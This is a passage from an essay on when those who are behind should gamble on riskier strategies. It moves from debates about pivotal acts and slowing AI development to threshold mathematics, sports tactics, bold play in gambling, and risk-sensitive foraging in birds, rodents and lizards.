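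In his argument about giving up, he identifies a real harm, but he doesn't show that it outweighs the benefits. In the same discussion, he imagined an opponent who thinks there is a 10% chance that a pivotal act will be necessary. Suppose such an act would have a 5% chance of working in that case. Ruling it out would then lower the overall chance of success by half a percentage point. If ruling it out also reduces fear and racing, that reduction only has to raise the chance of success in the other 90% of cases by about 0.6 percentage points to make up for the loss. Someone who thinks a pivotal act is almost certainly necessary will get a very different answer.

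Critch and Bensinger were also partly talking about different things. Most of the harms Critch listed come from AI developers that intend to act alone, while Bensinger was mainly defending people's freedom to discuss the possibility. A developer could renounce any intention to act alone while outsiders continued to analyse the option. Some disagreement remains, because Critch also wanted people to stop making ambiguous jokes about pivotal acts, which he thought might frighten anyone who took the jokes seriously.

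Another participant suggested that people who think disaster is very likely may favour acts that increase variance, and that slightly more optimistic people will be less keen. Bensinger agreed in general but said this was the wrong way to think about pivotal acts. He compared them to a particular key for a particular lock rather than a roll of the dice. He favoured them because he thought they had the best chance of working, and would not have wanted one that merely widened the range of results.

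The other participant thought pivotal acts had perhaps a 2% to 5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave about the same range for pivotal processes being how the future is saved, if it is saved at all. Each thought the other's preferred option was unlikely, so neither could have settled the matter by pointing that out.

### Calls for a slower pace

The 2022 judgement that regulation was even less likely to work than a pivotal act was a forecast about what people would do, and such forecasts can go out of date. In 2025, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published a proposal for an international agreement on advanced AI. The same year, Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D* made the choice of plan depend on how much political will there is. A public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, published the essay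 *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Nobody has to obey these calls for action. But they are evidence against the claim that no one with influence over AI development would ever ask for a slower pace, which is one thing people might have meant by calling the idea implausible. They are weaker evidence about whether competitors would slow down too, and weaker still about governments, which would have to enforce any binding limit. A mayor's open letter about the dam gives the neighbouring mayor some reason for hope, but much less than a crew already there would.

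The calls also don't prove that the pessimists of 2022 were wrong. Someone who gave an agreement a 5% chance wasn't claiming that nobody would propose one. Even if governments signed one, the estimate could still have been right, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. If the same person had given twenty political changes a 5% chance each and six had happened, that would be stronger evidence of excessive pessimism. It is also hard to know whether pessimism delayed the calls, because we don't know what would have happened if more people had pressed for regulation in 2022.

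Greenblatt's approach has a practical advantage here because a plan that depends on political will doesn't require anyone to decide once and for all whether the slower path is realistic. In the original village problem, a mayor could plan to repair the dam if the neighbour's crew is there by Tuesday and dig otherwise. If there is a 20% chance that the crew will come, and digging on Tuesday works as well as digging tonight, this plan gives the village a 32% chance of escaping (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%), compared with 20% for digging tonight.

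If both mayors adopt this plan, each will wait for the other's crew, and both will start digging on Tuesday. An AI developer that promises to slow down once its competitors do can end up in the same position. To avoid this, someone has to act first, or they have to find a way to act together.

### When the obstacle is time

Some plans would take decades even if everyone agreed to them. An August 2026 *FAQ* asks whether AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to help. Reprogenetics means engineering the genes that parents pass on to their children. Its supporters hope it could produce people intelligent enough to make AGI safe or find another way to avoid disaster. The obvious objection is that the children would need 15 or 20 years to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area*, a post about the same idea, estimated that somebody born today would take 20 to 25 years or more to become an active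 researcher.

The *FAQ* concedes that reprogenetics is almost totally useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but says no one should be confident that it will. Its argument uses a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. At a constant hazard rate of 5%, there is about a 13% chance of reaching year 40 without AGI and an 8% chance of reaching year 50. If reprogenetics would save the world in year 50, speeding it up to do so in year 40 would therefore reduce the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points. At a hazard rate of 10%, which the *FAQ* considers extremely aggressive, the reduction is still about 1 point.

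One percentage point matters a great deal when everyone could die. But the calculation assumes that the world would be safe by year 40, and that extra work now would bring that date forward by a decade. If there is only a one in five chance that both are true, and the work otherwise changes nothing, the 5 points fall to 1 and the 1 point falls to 0.2. The benefit also shrinks quickly at higher hazard rates. At 20% a year, even the full ten-year improvement adds only about 0.01 points.

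The author describes the piece as a collection of arguments in one direction, one of which is about how people divide their efforts. If everyone who believes AGI is coming soon turns away from slow projects without checking what the others are doing, hardly anyone will work on them, even though a few people should. The author asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the 3rd working on speeding up human intelligence amplification. This is a reasonable point about neglect, and it can hold even if AGI probably is coming soon, but it doesn't shorten the time that children with amplified intelligence would need to grow up.

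Unlike the mayors, supporters of reprogenetics can't remove their main obstacle by trusting each other. More money might shorten the research, but children would still take decades to grow up. Agreement could still help by delaying AGI. The author notes that if the world has only one long-term way out, bringing it forward by a year helps as much as making a pause in AGI development last a year longer. At a hazard rate of 10% a year, there is about a 7% chance that AGI won't arrive before a child born today turns 25. If governments agreed to halt AGI development for the first ten of those years, and the halt held, the chance would rise to about 21%.

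## Why more variance can help when the chances are low

The theatre manager and the mayors compared plans by their chances of success, and gave a plan no credit for widely spread results. But when the goal is to reach a threshold, such as a target score in a game, a wider spread can itself raise the chance of success.

### Reaching a threshold

Imagine a quiz team that needs 100 points in its last match to qualify for the final. It can stick to subjects it knows, which would bring in 90 points on average, or choose harder questions that are worth more. The harder questions would bring in only 85 points on average, but with a much wider spread. (The team and its scores are invented.)

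Suppose the team's score follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it measures spread in points rather than squared points. The score is then m + sX, where X is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The team reaches the threshold T if X is at least (T − m)/s. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the chance of this is

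Φ((m − T)/s),

where Φ(x) is the chance that X is below x.

The chance depends only on how many standard deviations lie between the team's average and the threshold. If m is below T, the ratio is negative, and a larger s brings it up towards zero, so the chance rises. If m is above T, a larger s brings the ratio down towards zero, so the chance falls. With T at 100, a weak team and a strong one should make opposite choices:

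| Team and approach | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak team, familiar subjects | 90 | 5 | 2.3% |
| Weak team, harder questions | 85 | 15 | 15.9% |
| Strong team, familiar subjects | 110 | 5 | 97.7% |
| Strong team, harder questions | 105 | 15 | 63.1% |

The harder questions lower each team's average score by 5 points. They make the weak team about seven times as likely to qualify, but they reduce the strong team's chance from near certainty to less than two in three.

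The weak team could give up much more than 5 points on average and still benefit from choosing the harder questions. Tripling the standard deviation improves its chances as long as its average shortfall, which is 10 points if it plays safe, stays below 30. The harder questions are therefore the better choice if they earn the team more than 70 points on average.

MacIver compares the effects of small increases in the average and in the spread. According to the formula, an extra point of standard deviation helps more than an extra point of average if the team is more than one standard deviation short. The weak team is two standard deviations short when it plays safe. Raising its average from 90 to 91 would increase its chance from 2.3% to 3.6%, but raising its standard deviation from 5 to 6 would increase that chance to 4.8%.

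However, a team whose average is below the threshold can't get its chance above 50% in this model, no matter how large the spread s becomes. To do that, it has to raise its average.

The spread also has to extend upward, toward the target. MacIver notes that the formula doesn't need a bell curve, but it assumes that the two plans' distributions have the same shape, apart from being stretched or shifted. Suppose a third approach would bring in 95 points nine times in ten and 45 points otherwise. Its average is 90 and its standard deviation is 15, so on a bell curve it would have about a 25% chance of reaching 100. It actually has no chance, because it never brings in more than 95 points and its spread comes mostly from the 45-point result.

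### Underdogs in sport

Skinner's *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011) applies the same reasoning to matches between two teams, where the threshold is the opponent's score, which also varies. His rule for a team with plenty of time left is to divide its expected final margin under each strategy by the standard deviation of that margin, and choose the strategy with the highest ratio. An underdog's expected margin is negative, so a larger standard deviation raises the ratio, and the best strategy may be one that loses by more on average.

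A basketball team that makes half of its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots averages one point per shot either way, but the variance is twice as high when it shoots threes. It should therefore shoot threes when it expects to lose and twos when it expects to win.

The choice is harder if the riskier shots also score less on average. Skinner considers a team that makes 50% of its twos and 30% of its threes, against an opponent that shoots only twos and makes 55% of them. Switching from twos to threes lowers the team's average score by 10% and raises the variance by 90%. By his rule, the team should switch if it trails by more than about 0.39 points per remaining possession.

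With 20 possessions left, that means a deficit of about 8 points. A team trailing by 4 points has about a 17% chance of winning if it shoots twos and 15% if it shoots threes, so it should shoot twos even though it will probably lose. At 12 points behind, the chances are about 1.3% with twos and 1.8% with threes, so threes are the better choice, but they improve the team's chances by only about half a percentage point.

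Skinner also considers an American football team that has to cover a certain distance in a limited number of plays. It can run for 3 yards, which works 90% of the time, attempt a 10-yard pass, which works 25% of the time, or throw a 50-yard "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass that works 2% of the time. These plays gain an average of 2.7, 2.5 and 1 yards per attempt. The team should run if it needs less than about 2.8 yards per play and throw Hail Marys if it needs more than about 4.9. In between, the 10-yard pass is usually best.

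The estimate of when to throw a Hail Mary is the least accurate, because a team usually needs only one to work and a bell curve describes that situation badly. Some cases are easy to calculate directly. A team that needs 50 yards from four plays can't get there with short passes, even if it completes all four, but if it throws four Hail Marys, there is a 7.8% chance that at least one will work.

An underdog can also benefit from a shorter game. Suppose both teams shoot only two-pointers, with the underdog making 50% and the favourite 55%. If each has 100 possessions, the underdog expects to lose by 10 points, the standard deviation of the margin is about 14, and its chance of winning is about 24%. If each has 25 possessions, it expects to lose by 2.5 points, the standard deviation is about 7, and its chance of winning is about 36% (counting a tie as half a win).

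A shorter game is better for the underdog, even though the final margin has a narrower spread, because the underdog needs more spread relative to its expected deficit. Cutting the number of possessions to a quarter cuts the expected deficit to a quarter but only halves the standard deviation. An underdog's coach who literally followed the claim that more variance helps would lengthen the game and make defeat more likely.

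Favourites should instead reduce variance. Skinner says a team that is ahead should give its opponent one certain point rather than a 50% chance of two. The average is the same, but a comeback becomes less likely. For the same reason, a team with a large enough lead late in the game can benefit from deliberately fouling an opponent to make them take one-point free throws, even if this slightly raises the opponent's average score.

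These calculations treat each play's success rate as fixed. In practice, defenders learn to expect a play that a team uses too often, so it is usually best to mix safe and risky plays. Skinner and Goldman (2015), in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball*, point out that in most situations a team maximises its chance of winning by trying to score as many points and concede as few as possible. The exceptions come mainly near the end of a game. When there is a lot of time left, a small advantage in average points per possession adds up and outweighs a difference in spread.

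### Bold and timid play

Suppose a gambler has 20 units of money and needs 40. She can bet any amount she has on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red and a winning bet pays an amount equal to her stake. If she bets everything at once, she has a 47.4% chance of reaching 40. If she bets one unit at a time until she reaches 40 or goes broke, her chance is only about 10.8%.

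The result reverses when the odds favor the gambler. If each bet wins 20 times in 38, one large bet succeeds 52.6% of the time, while unit bets succeed 89.2% of the time.

| Size of each bet | Bets won 18 times in 38 | Bets won 20 times in 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| 5 | 39.6% | 60.4% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 89.2% |

The difference comes from how much money she bets in total. At roulette, she loses an average of one nineteenth of each unit she stakes. If she bets all 20 units at once, she loses about 1 unit on average. If she bets one unit at a time, she makes about 298 bets and loses nearly 16 units on average. Large bets help her because she stakes less in total at unfavourable odds. They would hurt her if the odds were favourable, because her advantage would have fewer bets over which to accumulate.

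The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this problem in general. They used the name "bold play" for always betting everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. A gambler with 30 units who needs 40 would bet 10. Schweinsberg (2018) explains in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* that Dubins and Savage proved no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the goal when each bet is more likely to lose than to win. If the bets are favourable and have to be in whole units, the best strategy is to bet one unit at a time, which is often called timid play.

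Suppose the gambler has only 5 units and still needs 40, but the odds are in her favour. Betting one unit at a time gives her about a 42% chance of getting there. Bold play gives her about a 15% chance, because she must win three times in a row to turn 5 into 10, then 20, then 40. She will probably fail either way, but she should still take the smallest risks she can. A poor starting position isn't enough to justify a gamble if patient effort makes progress on average.

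This depends on having enough time. She will make about 221 unit bets on average, so if she has time for only three bets before the casino closes, she has to play boldly. The quiz team was in a similar position, because its match would end before steady play was likely to bring in 100 points.

A limit on stakes makes an unfavourable game worse. If the casino allows bets of at most 10 units, the best chance at roulette for the gambler with 20 falls from 47.4% to 44.8%. Bold play now means betting as much as the limit allows without overshooting the goal. It remains the best strategy when the limit is a third of the goal, a quarter, a fifth and so on. With other limits, a slightly smaller bet can be better.

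An example makes Schweinsberg's general explanation easier to follow. Suppose the gambler has $19.50, needs $40 and can't bet more than $12 at a time. If she bets $12 and loses, she has $7.50, and three wins in a row would take her to $15, $27 and $39, a dollar short. If she bets $11.50 and loses, she has $8, and three wins in a row would take her to $16, $28 and $40. When each bet is very unlikely to win, needing a fourth win is a serious disadvantage, so she should bet 50 cents less than the maximum.

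Schweinsberg proves that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the goal (one that can't be written as a ratio of whole numbers), there is always some starting amount for which bold play is not best, however close to fair the bets are. He also mentions an earlier result by Dubins that matters more outside casinos. If the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has, bold play may not be best even when every bet is unfavourable. A small business that finds it easier to attract customers as it grows may be in this position.

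### Racing an opponent

A player who is behind can also take too much risk. In *Optimal Strategy in "Guess Who?"*, Nica (2016) analyses a children's game in which two players take turns asking yes-or-no questions to identify each other's secret character. The first to narrow the possibilities down to one wins. To finish in the fewest questions on average, a player should always ask about half of the remaining characters, so that either answer eliminates half. Nica proves that this strategy is best for a player who is ahead or close behind, but not for one far behind.

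Suppose it is your turn, you have 20 characters left and your opponent has 4. Asking about 10 of them is safe, but gives you only a 10% chance of winning if both of you play well afterwards. Guessing a single character has a 5% chance of winning immediately, but a wrong guess eliminates only that character, and your overall chance is again 10%. The best question covers two characters, which gives you an overall chance of 12.5%. The answer is yes 10% of the time, leaving you with two characters and ahead of your opponent.

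The best question covers exactly as many characters as you need to get back in front, so the right number depends on your opponent's position. Nica suggests that the same reasoning applies to companies racing to bring a product to market. The company in front should take no risks, and the one behind should take the smallest risk that would let it catch up.

Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, considers a race in which the company behind can also give up. Two companies compete for a single prize, and each pays a running cost for as long as it stays in. Each can move forward at the same steady pace or take a gamble that changes its position at random. Only the leader can win, and the win comes at an unpredictable moment. Liu looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither company could do better by changing only its own.

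Liu finds that if the gamble is no better on average than steady progress, the leader moves steadily and the follower gambles. The follower does this however poor the gamble is, but drops out once the gap becomes too large. Two competitors moving at the same pace stay the same distance apart, so a follower who plays safe keeps spending money with no chance of winning. The result doesn't apply to a follower whose steady pace is faster than the leader's, because that follower has a better alternative to gambling.

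The follower will tolerate a larger gap before quitting when the prize is larger relative to the cost of staying in the race. A worse gamble makes the follower quit sooner. Making a win more likely at any given moment can increase or decrease the gap the follower will tolerate, because it makes being in front more valuable but leaves less time to catch up.

If the gamble is moderately better on average than steady progress, the leader still moves steadily while the race is close, but gambles when the follower is about to quit, hoping to widen the gap enough to end the contest. If the gamble is better still, both competitors always take it, simply because of its higher average gain.

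### From scores to log odds

People who discuss the risk of human extinction from AI have no scoreboard to look at, and many of them measure progress in log odds instead. The logistic curve converts log odds x into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is closely related to the quiz team's problem. Suppose AI safety research must reach quality T for humanity to survive, and its quality varies around an average m. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, the log odds of success are (m − T)/s, where s again measures the spread. Each extra point of average quality adds the same amount to the log odds, however far away the threshold is.

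The same increase in log odds adds more to the probability of success when that probability is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. Raising log odds by 0.1 adds about 0.2 percentage points when they start at −4, 2.5 points when they start at 0, and about 0.2 points when they start at 4. The curve of probability against log odds gets steeper until the probability reaches 50% and then flattens out, so it is convex below 50% and concave above.

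At log odds of −4, the chance of success is 1.8%. Suppose a project is equally likely to raise the log odds by 2, which makes the chance 11.9%, or lower them by 2, which makes it 0.25%. The average is 6.1%, more than three times the original chance. The project could add about 10 percentage points but subtract only about 1.5, because the chance was only 1.8% to begin with.

The same project would lower the average chance of success if the log odds started at 4, where the chance is 98.2%. The chance would become either 99.8% or 88.1%, an average of 93.9%. At log odds of 0, the average would stay at 50%.

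### Maximising log odds or the chance of survival

Yudkowsky's post about dying with dignity measured "dignity" in log odds of humanity's survival. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains this as a change of goal. People who care about humanity surviving, but think nothing they do gives it a decent chance, often do nothing. If they aim instead to increase the log odds of survival, they can make progress even when survival remains very unlikely. The summary warns that changing the goal may change the best course of action, though it reports Yudkowsky's view that changing one's beliefs to feel more hopeful would distort decisions more.

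The project that moves log odds up or down by 2 is an example of this danger. Someone who wants to maximize average log odds is indifferent to it, while someone at −4 who wants the best chance of survival should favor it. If the possible fall were 2.2 instead of 2, the first person would reject the project, even though it would still more than triple the chance of survival on average.

The first person would refuse even a tiny risk of making survival impossible, because a probability of zero has log odds of minus infinity and no possible gain could make up for it.

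Averaging log odds can also make free information seem harmful. Suppose a plan has an 11.9% chance of working if some theory is true and a 0.25% chance if it is false, and the theory is equally likely to be true or false. The plan's overall chance is 6.1%, so its log odds are about −2.7. A free test of the theory would change the log odds to either −2 or −6, which average −4. Someone whose real goal was to maximize average log odds would therefore have a reason to avoid the test, even though it can't make the plan worse.

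Yudkowsky may not have meant anyone to average log odds over gambles in this way. He may have meant log odds only as a unit for measuring progress, not as a quantity to maximise. They are convenient for people who disagree about how likely disaster is. Suppose a piece of research halves the odds of disaster. Someone who thought the risk was 20% would now put it at about 11%, while someone who thought it was 99% would put it at about 98%. They would seem to disagree about the value of the research, but would agree about how much it had changed the odds. Ladish, however, read the post as saying that people should maximise the log odds of survival.

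Log odds are a more sensible guide to individual decisions when many more opportunities are still to come. Suppose a group at −4 expects steady work to add 4 to its log odds over the next decade, whatever else happens. If it does nothing risky, it will end at 0, with a 50% chance of success. If it first takes the project that moves its log odds up or down by 2, it will end at either 2 or −2, and its chance will still average 50%, so the project no longer helps. If steady work will add 8 instead, the group will end at 4 without the project, and taking the project will reduce its average chance from 98.2% to 93.9%.

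The choice should therefore depend on where the group expects to end up, and its present chances can be misleading about that. (A group that was sure of the later improvement should already include it in its estimate, so it wouldn't put its chance of success at 1.8%.) The gambler with 5 units and favourable odds should also be patient, because she can expect her position to improve. Someone who is pessimistic *because* they expect no such improvement has a better reason to want more variance.

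### When most surprises are bad

The gain at −4 also depends on the project being equally likely to help or harm. Yudkowsky accepts that being wrong about the situation could turn out to make things easier, but he expects more surprises that make things harder. He compares this to rocketry, where misunderstanding the problem usually makes a rocket explode sooner rather than work better.

Even if he is right about this, the gain may not disappear. Suppose the project still moves the log odds by 2 in one direction or the other, starting from −4. With six bad surprises for every good one, the average chance of survival is about 1.9%, slightly above the original 1.8%. With seven, it falls to about 1.7%, and the project is no longer worthwhile.

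Good and bad surprises might instead differ in size. If they are equally common but both results are worse than expected by the same amount, the gain disappears when the average shift in log odds is about −1.3. The project then either raises the log odds by 0.7 or lowers them by 3.3.

When a project's results vary less, a smaller average loss is enough to cancel the gain from variance. If the results differ from their average by 1 in either direction, an average loss of about 0.4 cancels the gain. If they differ by 4, the average loss has to be about 3.3.

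Yudkowsky's claim is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't by itself establish the variance-reducing claim. He would also have to argue that bad surprises are common or large enough to outweigh the benefit of higher variance. That is easy to believe about a reckless project in a field nobody understands, but much harder about, say, funding several unusual lines of research and dropping those that don't work. Yudkowsky separately argues that people overestimate desperate schemes to begin with.

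### Does the starting level matter?

In the 2018 discussion of Ngo's post, someone also objected to the suggestion that people should seek variance below the threshold for survival and avoid it above, on the grounds that increasing the chance of survival is good at any level. A plan that is certain to raise it from 2% to 5% and one that is certain to raise it from 95% to 98% both add three percentage points, and both are worth having.

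The starting level alone is therefore not enough reason to prefer a gamble to an ordinary improvement. At log odds of −4, the project that moves them up or down by 2 is about as good as a certain gain of 1.3. A plan certain to add 1.5 would be better, since it would raise the chance of survival to 7.6%.

According to the objection, the starting level of risk could still matter if two further assumptions hold. One is that risk gets harder to reduce as it falls, so that going from 32% to 16% takes as much work as going from 16% to 8%. The other is that an attempt to reduce the risk might increase it, since otherwise there would be no possible setback to weigh against the gain.

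These assumptions need not lead to the logistic curve. Suppose instead that a project adds or subtracts the same number of percentage points whatever the initial chance of survival. A project equally likely to raise a 10% chance to 15% or lower it to 5% leaves the average at 10%, and the average would also stay the same if the chance started at 50% or 90%. Neither optimists nor pessimists would then have any reason to seek or avoid variance.

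The scale also affects how high the risk of disaster must be before people should want more variance. On the log odds scale, it must be above 50%. If projects are equally likely to halve the risk or double it, up to a maximum of 100%, the risk must be above about 67%.

Two people could therefore agree that the risk of disaster is 60% and still disagree about whether to take a 50/50 gamble. One might think it would either double or halve the *odds* of survival, which would raise the chance of survival from 40% to about 41% on average. The other might think it would either halve the *risk* of disaster or make disaster certain, which would lower the chance of survival to 35% on average.

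## What people and animals do when they are behind

Trailing sides can make the mistake of gambling when it doesn't help, or of playing safe when a gamble would have improved their chances. Finding out how often each mistake happens requires testing both whether those who are behind take more risk and whether the extra risk helps them. Many studies test only whether they take more risk.

### Replacing the goalkeeper

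An ice hockey team that is losing near the end of a game can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, leaving its net empty. Art Ross, the coach usually credited with inventing the move, tried it in 1931 when his team was a goal down with a minute to play. His team still lost, but other coaches copied him.

*Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) calculates when a hockey coach should replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker, using scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. When both goalkeepers are playing, each team has about a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When one team has replaced its goalkeeper, its chance rises to 1.97%, but its opponent's rises to 4.30%. The move therefore worsens the team's expected goal difference by about 0.14 goals a minute. It may still be worthwhile for a losing team, which has little reason to care how many goals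 it loses by.

Asness and Brown worked backwards from the end of the match in ten-second steps to find the best moment to replace the goalkeeper. At each step they compared the league points a team could expect from making the change now and from waiting, assuming the best decisions afterwards. A team one goal down should make the change with 6 minutes and 10 seconds left, a team two goals down with 13 minutes left, and a team three goals down before the final period begins. At the time, NHL coaches usually waited until the last minute or so.

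The same scoring rates show what a coach gives up by acting early. Suppose a team is one goal down with six minutes left. The table gives the chance of each outcome, ignoring anything after the next goal.

| Goalkeeper comes off | Team scores next | Opponent scores next | No more goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.8% | 18.8% | 62.4% |
| With one minute left | 23.1% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| Immediately | 28.4% | 61.9% | 9.7% |

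Acting immediately instead of waiting until the last minute adds about five percentage points to the team's chance of drawing level with the next goal, but it also doubles the chance that the team falls further behind.

Asness and Brown estimate that a team following their advice would earn about four more league points over an 82-game season than a team that never replaced its goalkeeper. In 2015–16, four more points would have put either of two teams into the playoffs.

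The conclusion that coaches wait too long holds even if the estimates are fairly far off. If the extra attacker were 25% less effective, a team one goal down should still pull its goalie with about four minutes left. Waiting until roughly the last minute would be right only if the attacker were 60% less effective. An early draft used incorrect scoring rates and recommended pulling the goalie with 5 minutes and 40 seconds left, the figure given in Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations*. Correcting the rates moved the best time by only half a minute. Earlier studies with other data and models mostly recommended pulling the goalie later than Asness and Brown do, but they also found that coaches waited too long.

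The exact times are less certain because the model treats all teams as average and their scoring rates as constant. Coaches rarely removed a goalkeeper early, so the scoring rates for an empty net come mostly from the closing minutes of matches. A leading team with six or thirteen minutes to shoot at an empty net might learn to score on it more often.

Hockey coaches take more risk when they are behind, but if the model is roughly right, they would do better to take it sooner.

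### A respectable defeat

Asness and Brown suggest that coaches understand hockey but earn their reputations partly by how they lose. A coach who removes the goalkeeper at 0–2 with ten minutes left and loses 0–5 will face harsh criticism. If he waits until the last minute and loses 1–2, he can say that his players worked hard and were unlucky. People also blame a coach more readily for an unusual decision that fails than for a missed opportunity.

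Some followers of American football suspect the same of their coaches. A team that is 30 points down with eight minutes left needs four touchdowns and doesn't have time to score them with short, safe passes. Its only hope is a series of long passes, most of which will fail. If the coach sticks to short passes, the team may score once or twice and lose by less, which looks better than a string of failed long passes and a 30-point defeat.

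Others reply that trailing football teams do change their tactics in the right direction, by playing faster and throwing riskier passes, but don't go far enough. They add that a coach may have good reasons to hold back. If a single win matters little in a long season, he may rest his best players so they don't get hurt. He may also save a trick play for a closer match, since it will surprise opponents only once.

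To test the reputation theory, researchers could compare coaches with secure jobs to coaches who are close to being sacked. If the theory is right, the secure coaches should gamble earlier when the score, time left and team quality are the same. Clubs should also be more likely to sack a coach after a heavy defeat than a narrow one, even if the heavy defeat came from a gamble that had improved the team's chances. If coaches are instead saving their players for later matches, their caution should disappear in the final of a knockout tournament. If they are making a mistake, some should change their behaviour when somebody shows them the numbers.

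Asness and Brown give examples from several sports rather than a test of this kind. They note that coaches eventually adopt better strategies, though it can take decades. This fits the reputation theory, because a move stops looking reckless once enough coaches make it, but slow learning would produce the same pattern.

If the reputation theory is correct, a cautious coach may be acting in his own interest. His own threshold goal is to keep his job, and a narrow defeat may serve that goal better than a slightly higher chance of winning.

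### Weightlifters

*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies weightlifters, who have to announce the weight they will attempt. This makes their risk-taking visible, whereas in most sports it is hard to tell a big risk from an erratic performance. Each lifter gets three attempts at each of two kinds of lift, and the heaviest successful attempt of each kind counts. Announcing a heavier weight is riskier because the lift counts for more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. On average, an extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points.

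The data covered 3,763 lifters at the Olympic Games and the world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters near the top of the ranking are usually stronger, so in their strictest estimates Genakos and Pagliero compared each lifter only with themselves at different stages of the same competition.

Lifters took more risk when they were behind, but not when they were far behind. A lifter in sixth place announced a weight at least 1.8 kg heavier than the same lifter would have announced in first place, about half the usual increase between attempts. Below sixth place the announced weights came down again, and lifters near the bottom took no more risk than the leaders.

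The lifters seem to have been responding to what they could win. The differences between neighbouring places were largest between first and second, where the gold medal was at stake, and between third and fourth, where winning any medal was at stake. Lifters with a close rival just above them and a distant one just below also announced about 1.2 kg more than lifters with close rivals on both sides.

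It is harder to tell whether the extra risk helped. Lifters attempting a given weight were at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed from sixth place than from first. Genakos and Pagliero think pressure hurt the leaders' performance, and they found that lifters also failed more often at more prestigious competitions. But this doesn't show that those in sixth place chose their weights wisely, since it only compares how well people lift at different ranks. The additional 1.8 kg lowered their chance of success by about 2 percentage points, and may or may not have won them enough medals to justify that.

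### Basketball teams

In *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann (2010) studied both questions together using matches from the 2007–08 National Basketball Association (NBA) season. They measured risk as the share of a team's shots that were three-point attempts. They published a journal version, *Incidence and Consequences of Risk-Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, in 2013.

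Basketball teams that were behind attempted more three-pointers, but this was inefficient in the vast majority of cases. It raised a team's chance of winning only if the team was far behind, which fits Skinner's calculations.

These teams didn't choose their shots at random, so the threes may not have caused all of the apparent harm. A team that struggles to get close to the basket may shoot more threes and also be more likely to lose. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that trailing alone justifies a gamble.

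One possible mistake is to start gambling too soon. Goldman and Rao argue in *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?* that a trailing team should value risk more as time runs out. Skinner and Goldman describe another study by Goldman and Rao, in which NBA players took more risk when their team was behind, as they should. But the players also took more risk when their team was far ahead, when players who understood the value of variance would have protected the lead.

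Other studies cast doubt on whether trailing competitors always take more risk. Böheim, Freudenthaler and Lackner (2016), in *Gender Differences in Risk-Taking*, found that men's professional basketball teams took more risk towards the end of matches when a successful gamble could secure the win, while women's teams took less. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examined two-stage contests between professional teams, where one team could start the second stage behind. It found no support for the prediction that the trailing team would take more risk because it had nothing to lose.

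### Hungry animals

Biologists have their own version of the threshold argument, in which missing the threshold means death. Suppose a small bird has time for ten more visits to a feeder before dark. One feeder gives four seeds at every visit. The other gives either none or eight, with equal chances. Both provide 40 seeds on average. If the bird needs 44 seeds to survive the night, it will certainly die if it uses the steady feeder, but it has about a 38% chance of surviving if it uses the variable one, which must pay out at least six times. If it needs only 36, the steady feeder is certain to keep it alive and the variable one will do so only about 62% of the time. (The bird's needs are invented.)

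According to the energy budget rule, an animal should prefer a variable food source to a steady one if it would starve on the average yield, and the steady one otherwise.

Thomas Caraco and his colleagues reported the best-known early test in 1980, using small birds called yellow-eyed juncos. The birds chose between a feeder that gave four millet seeds at every visit and one where the number varied (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996, *Risky Theories*). Both feeders gave the same amount on average (*Irrational risk aversion in an ant*). The juncos preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it, as the rule predicts.

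In 2013, Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed more than three decades of research on the rule and found that most studies failed to show the predicted switch. The share of failures had grown over time, even though journals were probably more willing to publish positive results. They also argued that nobody should have expected the early experiments to support the rule, because the models assumed, implausibly, that the animals knew all the probabilities. A bird has to learn from its own visits how often a feeder is empty. They recommended replacing that assumption with realistic models of how animals learn and process information.

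Tests on other species have given mixed results. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice chose between two levers that gave the same amount of sugar solution on average, one less predictably than the other. Well-fed mice had no preference, but mice deprived of food or water avoided the unpredictable lever, the opposite of what the rule predicts. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time at risky food patches than at safe ones when the next patch was close. When it was far away, which made food harder to get, they divided their time equally, so they became less cautious but didn't start to prefer risk.

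Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, found a clearer switch. They trained 46 wild-caught lizards to associate one coloured dish with two mealworms and another with either none or four. They then gave each lizard 28 opportunities to choose, either twice a day or twice on every third day, with 48 hours of hunger in between. The lizards that ate daily chose the steady dish 9.9 times on average and the variable dish 7.3 times. The hungry ones chose the steady dish 7.5 times and the variable dish 10 times. (The lizards often made no choice at all.)

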